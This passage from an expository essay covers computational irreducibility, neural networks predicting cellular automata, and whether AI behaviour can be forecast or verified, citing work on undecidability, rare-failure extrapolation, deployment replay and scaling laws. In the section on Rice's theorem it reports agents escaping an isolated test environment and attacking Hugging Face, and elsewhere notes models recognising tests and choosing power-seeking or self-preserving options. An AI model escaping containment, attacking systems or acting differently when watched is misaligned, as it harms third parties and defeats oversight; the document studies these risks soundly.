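The signs of how a particular run will end appear late. Chains of cells in the same state connect the two vortices of a pair, and some of these chains wrap around the grid. When only one pair is left, the wrapping chains become rarer if the pair is going to disappear. On a 26 by 26 grid, they were gone hundreds of steps before the last pair disappeared in runs that froze, but only tens of steps before in runs that ended in straight waves. There was no comparable sign for spirals. An observer who follows the chains can therefore skip the last part of some runs, but has to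 simulate everything before it.

### Several steps at once

The cells' automaton takes thousands of steps to reach its ending, but researchers have also tested how far ahead networks can predict an exact state over a small number of steps. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) tested transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Elementary rules read three cells, but the rules in this experiment read five, which allows 2^32 of them, about 4.3 billion. The network received ten rows of 20 cells, produced by a rule absent from its training, and had to predict a later row.

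A four-layer network predicted 96% of the cells in the next row correctly, but only 80% two rows ahead and less than 75% three or four rows ahead. Supplying the rule made the forecast two rows ahead nearly perfect, but accuracy further ahead was still about 75%, so working out the rule was not the only difficulty.

*Beyond Memorization* (2025) repeats the experiment but counts a forecast as correct only if all 20 cells are right. It also compares direct forecasts with those of a network trained to write out every intermediate row first.

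| Rows ahead | Cells right, direct forecast (Burtsev) | Whole rows right, direct forecast (*Beyond Memorization*) | Whole rows right, intermediate rows written out (*Beyond Memorization*) |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 1 | 96% | 95% | over 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | over 90% |
| 3 | under 75% | under 25% | over 90% |
| 4 | under 75% | under 25% | over 90% |

Adding layers improved the direct forecasts. Burtsev found that predicting one, two, three and four rows ahead took 2, 4, 7 and 10 layers respectively when training also covered the rows in between. In *Beyond Memorization*, forecasts three rows ahead kept improving up to about 12 layers, while those four rows ahead remained poor even with 16. Making the layers wider barely helped.

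Networks can also learn to write out useful steps without seeing examples of them. One network in *Beyond Memorization* could write intermediate text before answering and was rewarded based only on its final answer. It learned to predict three rows ahead. The same study turned a seven-cell automaton into a game in which friends around a table raise or lower their hands. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025 that reasons in writing before it answers, predicted 72% of the games correctly one round ahead and 69% four rounds ahead.

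A network can predict single cells accurately and still often fail at longer forecasts. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) showed networks eight frames of an automaton on an 8 by 8 grid and had them predict the next eight. The automata were relatives of the Game of Life, with rules the networks had not seen in training. A standard convolutional network got 96.3% of the cells right but predicted only 18.9% of the runs without an error. Each run contains 512 predicted cells, so even a network with 99.9% accuracy per cell and independent errors would get only about 60% of runs (0.999^512) entirely right.

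The same gap appears between predicting one step and predicting several. According to *The Geometry of Logic* (2026), a transformer called LifeGPT predicted the next state of the Game of Life perfectly on 109 of 110 test boards. Guo and Liu trained a version of LifeGPT on their harder task, which has unseen rules and eight steps, and it completed 64.2% of the runs.

Guo and Liu then found small changes that made the forecasts almost perfect. One change stored each observed neighbourhood with the colour that followed it, so the network could look up what had happened in the same situation before. A network with only 2,600 weights and this kind of memory completed every test run on unseen rules. It learned to work out an unknown rule from a few frames and apply it without error.

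It did so by simulation, however, producing each frame from the one before. Networks that produced all the frames together did much worse. Guo and Liu tested diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it gradually. One completed 42.2% of its Game of Life runs when it worked on all eight frames at once. With the same weights, it completed 99.9% when it finished each frame before starting the next.

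A network's failure to learn a process is weak evidence that no shortcut exists. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), networks learned Rule 110, which is universal, more easily than Rule 150, which makes each cell the XOR of all three cells above it, or Rule 90, which has a shortcut in Lucas's formula. Training can also miss a solution that the network is large enough to represent. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (Bibin and Dereventsov, 2024) describes a network with 23 weights that carries out one step of the Game of Life exactly. Feeding its output back in gives any number of steps with the same weights. But when Bibin and Dereventsov trained such minimal networks on pairs of boards three or more steps apart, none learned the task.

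### Why the number of layers matters

The units in one layer of a network can compute at the same time, but each layer needs the output of the one before it. The number of layers therefore limits the parallel time of a single pass, however wide the layers are. A network with 12 layers does about 12 rounds of work whether it is predicting row 10 or row 1,000,000.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* expresses this limit in terms of circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of levels and a polynomial number of gates. Earlier theorems showed that transformers and several other kinds of network can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of layers and the numerical precision stay fixed and the width grows only polynomially with the input. Predicting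 Rule 110 is P-complete, so if TC⁰ does not contain all of P, no network of this kind can predict Rule 110 correctly for every starting row and number of steps.

The argument assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which most computer scientists expect but no one has proved. It also concerns the worst case, so a network could still be right about most of the starting rows that people care about. It rules out only exact answers, and *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* acknowledges that a parallel method may approximate the answer to an inherently sequential problem well enough for practical use.

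The theorem doesn't explain the poor results on four-step forecasts, either. With a rule that reads five cells, a cell's state after four steps depends on 17 starting cells. Once the rule is known, a table with 2^17 = 131,072 entries gives the answer in a single look-up, and a network with few layers could in principle contain that table. The need for ten layers in Burtsev's experiment therefore reflects what training finds with a given amount of data and a given network size.

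A network with a fixed number of layers can represent a shortcut for predicting Rule 90 any number of steps ahead, although training might not find it. Such a network can implement a circuit that uses Lucas's theorem to check all the starting cells at once and find the ones whose XOR gives the answer. Majority gates can then compute that XOR in a fixed number of levels, however many cells it includes.

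A network can escape the limit by feeding its output back in as input. When a language model writes out its reasoning, it runs through all its layers again for each new piece of text, so writing more text allows more sequential computation. Running the same layers repeatedly before giving an answer has a similar effect. But repetition does not always help. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* proves that a diffusion model based on a TC⁰ network remains within TC⁰ however many denoising steps it takes.

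*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated passes on Rule 110. A four-layer network read four unrelated rows of 24 cells, losing direct access to each row after reading it, and then had to predict the state of each row's first cell after 32 steps of the rule. With one pass over each row, it answered correctly about 10% of the time, close to guessing. Accuracy rose to about 20% with two passes and over 30% with three or four. Lee and colleagues gave every version the same amount of training data and note that a network that failed might have succeeded with more.

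Writing out intermediate steps and making repeated passes let a network do more sequential work, but they don't make that work unnecessary. A network that writes out every intermediate row is simulating the automaton, usually with much more computation than an ordinary program would need.

### What a limited observer can learn

A network that lacks the time to simulate a process may still learn something about its results. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much by using epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data.

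The definition considers programs that assign a probability to every possible set of data. If a program P gives the actual data X a probability P(X), a code based on P needs about log₂ 1/P(X) bits to specify X. For example, data with a probability of 1/8 take 3 bits. Somebody who doesn't have P also needs the program itself, which is |P| bits long. For a time limit T, let P* be the program with the smallest total

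|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E stands for the average over the possible data. Only programs that can calculate the probabilities, and generate samples from them, within the time limit are allowed. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average number of bits that remain to be specified:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Suppose the data are 1,000 bits long. A 50-bit program that treats them as coin tosses leaves all 1,000 bits to specify, for a total of 1,050. A 300-bit program that captures some of the patterns leaves 500, for a total of 800. A 100-bit program reproduces the data exactly but is very slow. If the time limit excludes the slow program, the epiplexity is 300 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 500. If the limit is long enough to run it, the epiplexity falls to 100 bits and the entropy to zero.

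Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the data, however long it takes to run. The output of a pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program produces it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the same output has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity, which is the structure such an observer can learn from the data.

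Nobody can search through all the programs that meet a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. They record how many bits a network needs to encode each new piece of data as it trains. The more this number falls, and the longer it takes to fall, the more the network has learned from the data. A slower but more rigorous method calculates how many bits someone would need to reconstruct the trained network by repeating its training on data generated by another network. The first method usually gives estimates several times larger than the second, but the two mostly rank data in a similar order. The results therefore depend on the networks and the method as well as the data.

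Finzi and colleagues applied the measure to Rules 15, 30 and 54. They ran each rule for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells and trained transformers to predict the last row from the first, using a dataset of 100 million tokens (the units in which a network reads data). Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's colour, so after 48 steps the whole row has moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly, and both the epiplexity and the entropy were low. On Rule 30 they made no progress, so the entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity close to zero. On Rule 54, which produces gliders, the networks kept improving slowly with more computing time. Its epiplexity was high and its entropy moderate.

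The result for Rule 30 applies to 48 steps and to the computing time these networks had. In another experiment, with only eight steps, the networks learned to predict the last row of Rule 30 as well as possible. They did worse at inferring the first row from the last.

A network may also need to learn a computation that the process itself never performs. Finzi and colleagues ran Rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid the first few cells of the starting row from the networks. The best possible predictor remains uncertain by one bit for each hidden cell, and the networks matched this. But the computing time they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if they were trying every possible combination of values for those cells, which running the rule does not require.

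### Gliders as a substitute for simulation

A program with enough time can predict any Game of Life board from the rule alone, even though the rule doesn't describe gliders. A program without time to update the board 1,000 times can instead recognise a glider in the starting pattern and predict that it will end up 250 cells along the diagonal, if nothing gets in its way. To handle collisions, the program also needs a list of objects, their speeds, and what happens when they meet. This list makes the program longer than the rule but much faster to use.

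Finzi and colleagues base a definition of emergence on this trade-off. They compare two observers, one with much less computing time than the other. Both need programs of about the same length to predict a single step, however large the board. But the observer with less time needs a longer program to predict many steps, and the difference in length grows without limit as the board gets larger. Finzi and colleagues expect the Game of Life to meet this definition, since larger boards contain more kinds of objects, but have not proved it.

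Finzi and colleagues did find an example of the trade-off in Rule 54. One network predicted the final row directly, while another worked through the intermediate rows. With little computing time, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose as it received more. Above a certain amount, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and the epiplexity fell sharply. They think that the direct network had been learning more and more gliders and collisions, and that the step-by-step network had found the short rule. This is plausible, but the measurements show only how much information the networks absorbed, not what it represents.

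A list of gliders can give useful forecasts of a process that has no strict shortcut. The list is not a strict shortcut itself, because it has to keep growing and will be wrong whenever it lacks an object or a collision. It needs only patterns that occur often enough to be worth learning, whereas a coarse-graining needs a simple rule that holds for every possible block of cells.

### Weather and proteins

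In practice, learned models have competed most successfully with simulations in weather forecasting. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began making regular forecasts with a neural network called AIFS, alongside its physical model. The centre reported that AIFS was up to 20% more accurate than the physical model on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

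AIFS is nevertheless a simulation. The physical model divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 kilometres wide and applies the equations of motion every few minutes. AIFS uses cells about 30 kilometres wide and moves forward six hours at a time, using each predicted state to produce the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and a twenty-day forecast takes 80. AIFS reduces the computation by a large constant factor, but it does not provide a shortcut, because the computation still grows in proportion to the length of the forecast.

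The physical model is also easier to beat than an exact simulation would be. It has to estimate the effects of clouds and other things too small for its grid, and a network trained on decades of past weather can learn to correct some of the resulting errors. By contrast, simulating Rule 30 gives the exact answer, so a network can at best match its accuracy. AIFS still relies on physical modelling for much of its training data and for the estimate of the current weather that each forecast starts from.

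Some of what such a network learns is statistical. If it is trained to minimise the average squared error, it tends to blur a storm whose position is uncertain, because averaging the possible positions gives the lowest expected error. Forecasters can reduce the blurring by training a network to generate many possible forecasts instead of one average. These show the uncertainty better, but they don't identify which forecast will come true.

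Protein-structure prediction avoids simulation more completely. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Simulations of folding typically calculate the atoms' motion in steps of about two femtoseconds, so a protein that takes a millisecond to fold needs about 500 billion steps. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, can predict the final shape in minutes without simulating the folding. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about the width of an atom.

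But AlphaFold and a simulation calculate different things from different information. A simulation starts from the chain and the forces between its atoms, and calculates the shape at every moment. AlphaFold predicts only the final shape, using many thousands of shapes that scientists have measured in the laboratory. It also compares the protein with related ones in other species, because amino acids that touch in the folded shape tend to change together during evolution.

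An irreducible process can have a predictable end, so a protein's predictable final shape does not show that its folding is reducible. Natural selection has favoured proteins that fold reliably into a working shape, which may be why their final shapes are much easier to learn than the row Rule 30 produces after 48 steps from a random start.

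## Forecasting what a trained AI system will do

People use neural networks to make predictions, and they also want to predict what the networks themselves will do. Several writers have used computational irreducibility or undecidability to argue that nobody can foresee what advanced AI systems, including language models, will do.

1. A language model that writes intermediate text can carry out any computation.
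2. Arbitrary computation has no general shortcut.
3. Therefore, the only way to learn how a language model will behave is to run it.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, reaches a similar conclusion without the premise about universality. Worden argues that engineers can trust a device in situations they haven't tested because their tests support a theory of the device that also covers those situations. For a large network, the only theory would be a list of its billions of connection weights, and the only way to get a prediction from that list is to run the network. On this view, a test of the network shows only how it behaves in that test.

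### A language model as a universal computer

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) proved that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro can carry out any computation. They made it simulate a Lag system, a simple computer whose only memory is a string of symbols. At each step, the computer looks up the string's first two symbols in a table of rules, adds the one or two symbols listed there to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

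Their Lag system has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, and it emulates a universal Turing machine. They put all the rules into the model's prompt, followed by the first two symbols of the string, and used the model's output as the new symbols. With the randomness in the output switched off, the model applied all 2,027 rules correctly. Since each call contains only the rules and two symbols, these checks cover runs of any length.

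The setup is unusual. The string must be able to grow without limit, and only 16 of the rules make it longer. Without those 16 rules, the system would have a fixed amount of memory and would not be universal. The system is also very slow. When the string has n symbols, moving the Turing machine's head one place to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n calls to the model, or 980,400 calls for 100 symbols.

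Even in this case, nobody has to run Gemini to predict its output. A small program that looks up the same 2,027 rules produces the same string with a tiny fraction of the computation. Running the Turing machine directly also avoids the 980,400 steps. There may still be no shortcut for the computation encoded in the string.

### From what a model can do to what it does

A universal system doesn't always carry out complicated computations. Rule 110 leaves an all-white row white, and a language model correcting someone's spelling is not emulating a Turing machine, although a different prompt could make it do so.

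Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, tries to close this gap by proving that autonomous agents are computationally universal. An agent counts as autonomous if its internal state doesn't depend only on the current input, its actions come partly from its internal logic, and it can read and change its environment. A heating controller with a timer meets these conditions but can't carry out arbitrary computations. The theorem therefore also requires the agent to pursue arbitrary goals, and the proof uses a goal that requires emulating a universal machine, which comes close to assuming the result.

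Azadi's definition of irreducibility also confuses the length of a program with its running time. It requires the shortest program that turns the input into the output to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process itself is such a program, and its length stays the same however long it runs. A process whose running time keeps growing therefore can't meet the definition.

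Arbitrary computation has no general shortcut, but this rules out only methods that must work for every program. The proofs use programs designed to defeat the predictor. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and with programs built to contradict the checker, and found that the difficulty came from the adversarial programs rather than typical ones. Random programs are very different from trained networks, so this is weak evidence about AI, but it does show that a worst-case theorem can hold while most cases are easy.

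Most safety questions also concern broad features of behaviour. Suppose a user asks an AI agent for the colour of the centre cell in row 1,000,000 of Rule 30, and the agent writes a program to find it. There is no known shortcut for computing the colour, but whether the agent will delete the user's files along the way probably doesn't depend on it. Irreducibility alone doesn't make broad outcomes hard to predict, though they can be, as the signalling-cell automaton with three endings shows.

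Worden objects that an arbitrarily small change to a network's input might completely change its output. This is a good reason not to guarantee the result for a particular untested input, but tests can still help estimate how often the system will fail. In Worden's example, a program that multiplies numbers by looking them up in a huge table of unknown origin has passed 120 tests. If the testers chose their problems at random from the ones users will pose, a program that failed on more than 2.5% of those problems would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. Pollsters reason in the same way without a theory of how each voter decides. But the estimate covers only the average over a known population of inputs, and it may fail when users start posing different kinds of problems.

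### Rice's theorem and alignment

Another argument is about whether anyone can verify that an AI system is aligned, meaning it does what its designers intend. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) assumes there is a program that labels any output as acceptable or unacceptable for a given input. A model is aligned if all its outputs are acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible model whether it is aligned.

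The proof resembles the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. It uses a model that runs the verifier on the model's own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) goes much further, claiming to prove from undecidability and irreducibility that misalignment is inevitable. This doesn't follow, because the theorem only rules out a single algorithm that sorts all possible systems into aligned and misaligned ones. A particular system could still be aligned, and someone might be able to prove it. For example, a program that always prints the same harmless sentence is easy to verify, although it isn't useful.

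Undecidability limits what tests can establish. A single failure proves that a program is unsafe, but safety is a claim about every possible input, so no list of passed tests can prove it. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) illustrates this with an incident from July 2026. Agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities to escape an isolated environment that OpenAI had tested and validated. About 700 of the agents then attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

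Using AI to look for failures doesn't remove the limit. Kang and Kim prove that any automated search with a computable budget will miss failures in infinitely many unsafe programs, no matter how good the model that suggests what to try is. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) applies Rice's theorem to AI systems that act as verifiers. It proves that if people can trust a system to be accurate about whether programs reach harmful states, that system cannot be a human-level reasoner at that task. But both results are about programs in general, and Kang and Kim point out that a proof can still show that a particular program is safe, although some risk remains even then.

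### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues propose building systems that are easier to verify instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. Designers could start with a few components they have proved aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. They could also ensure that the system always halts, as an ordinary neural network does after a fixed amount of computation. If the network's input has L bits, a verifier can in principle run it on all 2^L possible inputs and apply the judge to each output, so alignment becomes decidable.

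Even a decidable question can be infeasible to answer by checking every input. A prompt of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2^8,000 possible values, or about 10^2,408. Pérez-Acle proves a related limit for rules that cover only a program's first T steps. Running the program for T steps always shows whether it follows the rule, but any checker that is always right must take nearly that long on some program.

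One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program did not perform the action in tests of up to a million steps. Proving that it never will would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists.

Another difficulty is that an agent program may call a language model repeatedly until it finishes a task, and it might never finish. Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps or force the system into a final state after a certain time. They acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned.

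Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this works only for a fixed system, not for one that can rewrite itself. No algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change, but developers can still test or verify a particular new version before they use it. A program that rewrites itself within fixed memory and a fixed number of steps is also one finite system, so the argument from halting still applies to it. The objection is stronger if the system can acquire more memory or time.

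Melo and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to have the judge check every output before it takes effect and have the system replace any unacceptable output with a safe one. This requires no forecast. Worden recommends similar guardrails to keep the whole system safe whatever the network does. Pérez-Acle likewise shows that a gatekeeper doesn't need to classify every program if it has a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

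This moves the difficulty to the judge. Someone has to define unacceptable outputs precisely enough for a program to detect them. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that results from a series of individually harmless steps.

### Running a copy beforehand

Irreducibility limits forecasts of the weather and of AI systems in different ways. Developers can copy a trained model, run the copy to see what it does, and reset it to try again, which nobody can do with the atmosphere. The copy produces the same output as the original if both get the same input and random numbers and the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order.

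Irreducibility doesn't prevent a trial run, because a trial run is a simulation, but the trial may take about as much computation as the real run. If developers knew every future input, they could check every output before release by doubling the total computation. Other obstacles matter more in practice.

Forecasting what a trained AI system will do is difficult partly because nobody knows its future inputs. Users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their prompts until something works. A dangerous behaviour may also be too rare to appear in any practical number of trials.

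Long interactions are also hard to test in advance because developers can copy an agent, but not the people and websites it will deal with. Each action can change what the agent encounters next, so a small early difference may lead to a very different outcome. The agent may not know how far ahead its forecasts are reliable. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) sketches a proof that no agent can compute this limit for every chaotic environment.

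Finally, developers often want to know what a model will do before they have trained it, when there is nothing to copy.

### One in a million

Suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing some dangerous behaviour. The probability that the behaviour appears at least once in 10,000 independent tests is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. If people send the model a billion queries after release, the expected number of cases is 1,000.

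Passing all the tests therefore gives little information about behaviour this rare. The table shows what testers can conclude from seeing no failures, assuming the tests resemble real use.

| Tests, all passed | Chance of this result if the true rate is one in a million | Highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence | Cases in a billion uses at that rate |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 10,000 | 99% | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
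| 100,000 | 90% | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 5% | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

This problem arises from the number of cases, not the computation each one takes, so it is unrelated to irreducibility. It would be just as serious for a model that computed its output in one step.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A query that produces a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one in a small fraction of further attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet occurred in testing. The paper calls the chance that a query produces the behaviour the query's elicitation probability.

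They estimate the probability p for each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Statistical theory suggests that for many distributions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then ln S is approximately aψ + b for some constants a and b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries:

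ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Suppose that the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 10^−4. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. The method assumes that it will shrink by the same factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold. It would then be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, which is a probability of nearly 2%. A model that looks safe in 1,000 tests could therefore have a serious weakness that appears only with many more queries.

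Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared them with the results for much larger samples. They also compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than using only the highest. The table shows their average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale to factors.

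| What they forecast | Typical error, highest scores only | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|:-:|:-:|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 test queries) | 20 times | 300 times |

An error of 50 times is less serious than it sounds because many of the probabilities were tiny. For the worst query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

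Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked whether they contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

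They also tested whether different developer instructions could lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability of such a choice was 0.05 overall and 0.14 in the most important cases, where no instruction in the test set had made the harmful choice more likely than not. A model's answers to these questions may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

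The method simulates the model on every test query, but reduces the number of runs needed in two ways. First, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, so one run gives the probability of a particular sentence. Sampling would need about a million runs to produce a one-in-a-million sentence once. Second, the method extrapolates, so a forecast for 100,000 queries needs no more runs than a forecast for 10,000. This shortcut predicts a statistic, but it doesn't predict the exact output or identify the dangerous query.

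Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most a thousandfold. They think the method could extend to much larger deployments, but forecasting a billion uses from 1,000 tests would be a millionfold extrapolation. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so the results don't show how accurate the forecasts remain when users change their habits or attackers adapt.

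### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make test inputs more realistic by using past conversations. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a method that takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's reply, and generates a new one with the model OpenAI plans to release. Researchers look for new kinds of failure in these replies and count how often each kind occurs to forecast its rate after release. They then compare the forecasts with the rates measured in real conversations with the released model.

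According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tested replay on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI's paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compares replay with simpler forecasts for types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate would continue in 8 of 11 cases, and more accurate than using a set of deliberately difficult prompts in 4 of 4. These results are encouraging, but the number of cases is small.

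Models can sometimes recognise an artificial test and behave differently because of it. Replay also reduces this problem. Models identified replayed conversations as tests about as often as they did real ones, which was not true of traditional evaluations.

Replay relies entirely on simulation, since every forecast comes from running the model that OpenAI intends to release. It therefore needs many samples to measure rare behaviours. The website gmagazine reports that the method cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, which would rule out a one-in-a-million behaviour.

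Past conversations are also an imperfect guide to long interactions. The user's later messages were replies to the older model, so once the new model responds differently, the rest of the recorded conversation may no longer make sense. Testers then have to simulate the user, and any websites or tools the model tries to use. Outside researchers can rarely run these tests because, as OpenAI notes on its alignment blog, user conversations are private and companies usually can't share them.

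### Predicting a model before training it

Training is a long computation. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, and nobody knows a general shortcut to the final weights of a large language model. But developers can predict some of the finished model's average properties from much smaller models.

The most predictable property is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that the loss falls smoothly as models, datasets and computing budgets grow. Such regularities are called scaling laws. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs:

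L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and A, B and E are constants. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset were. A tenfold increase in N divides the second term by about 2.2, and a tenfold increase in D divides the third by about 1.9. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

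A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts a larger model's loss, or average prediction error. The small runs are simulations of smaller systems, and the formula lets developers estimate the large model's loss without training it. The gas law similarly predicts pressure without following the molecules. However, developers can't tell from the loss what the model will write in reply to a particular question.

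Specific abilities are harder to predict than the loss. One reason is that smooth improvement on single steps can cause sudden improvement on whole tasks. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 11% of tasks with ten independent steps, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 60%.

Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tried to deal with this by predicting in two stages. They used small models to predict the large model's loss on each task, then used that loss to predict its accuracy. The small models took 1% as much computation to train as the large ones. In work presented in 2025, they predicted the accuracy of two large models to within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests. On four other tests, the average error was 6.9 points.

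Also in 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues re-examined published data on how performance on particular tasks changes with scale. They found predictable trends in only 39% of cases, and seemingly minor changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) similarly concludes that predictions in deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity applies to a falling stone and the Moon.

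Dangerous behaviour is also hard to forecast because scaling laws usually describe only the initial training on large amounts of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and complete long tasks, so two models with the same loss after initial training can behave very differently by the time people use them. Developers also have no trend to extrapolate if none of the smaller models shows the behaviour.

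## Compressing a trained network into a simple theory

Scaling laws predict a network's average loss, but a theory of how a trained network responds to different inputs would have to cover much more of its behaviour. It is unclear whether anyone can find such a theory that is simpler than the network itself.

### Length, cost and error

A good simple theory of a network is short, requires little computation to use, and has low error. Its length is the number of bits it takes to write down, and its error is how far its answers differ from the network's over some stated set of inputs.

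It is easy to keep two of them low by letting the third grow.

| Candidate theory | Length | Cost of use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of every input and its output | Enormous | One look-up | None |
| "It always answers no" | A few bits | Almost nothing | Usually large |
| The code, data and random seed used in training | Sometimes short | A repeat of the training | None |
| The network's own weights | Long | One run per input | None |

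Elementary cellular automata show the same contrast. Lucas's theorem gives a short, exact theory of Rule 90 that takes little computation to use. The only known exact theory of Rule 30 is also short, but using it takes a lot of computation.

Running a network once to find its output for one input takes little computation, so a theory of the network is most valuable for questions about many inputs at once, such as whether any prompt makes the network reveal a password. With only the weights, the obvious way to answer that question is to run every prompt.

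*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) divides the length of an explanation into the length needed to describe the network's parts and the length needed to convey what each part means. The second length depends on what the reader already understands.

### A short recipe for a large network

The training code, data and random seed determine a network's weights exactly if the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order. For a language model, they are usually a longer description than the weights themselves, because developers commonly train on at least 20 tokens of text per weight. A token of English takes about four bytes and a weight about two, so at 20 tokens per weight the text is about 40 times as large as the network.

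AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go without such data by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Finzi and colleagues use it as an example because the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large and play better than any human.

The recipe doesn't explain any of AlphaZero's moves. To predict a move from the recipe, someone would have to repeat the training, which took millions of games, and then run the trained network on the position.

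The weights therefore have a short description, but computing them from it takes a long time. They are logically deep, in Bennett's sense, if every description of nearly the same length is also slow. This seems likely, but nobody has proved it. Depth is also a property of the exact list of weights, and a theory of the network's behaviour doesn't need that list. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the list without changing any move the network makes.

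The rules of chess are a short, exact theory of perfect play, since a program could in principle use them to search every possible game. That search would require far too much computation to carry out. AlphaZero's network is a much longer substitute that takes little computation to use but is sometimes wrong. Kolmogorov complexity captures almost none of what is gained by replacing the search with the network, which is one reason Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity.

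### Computations that happen to work

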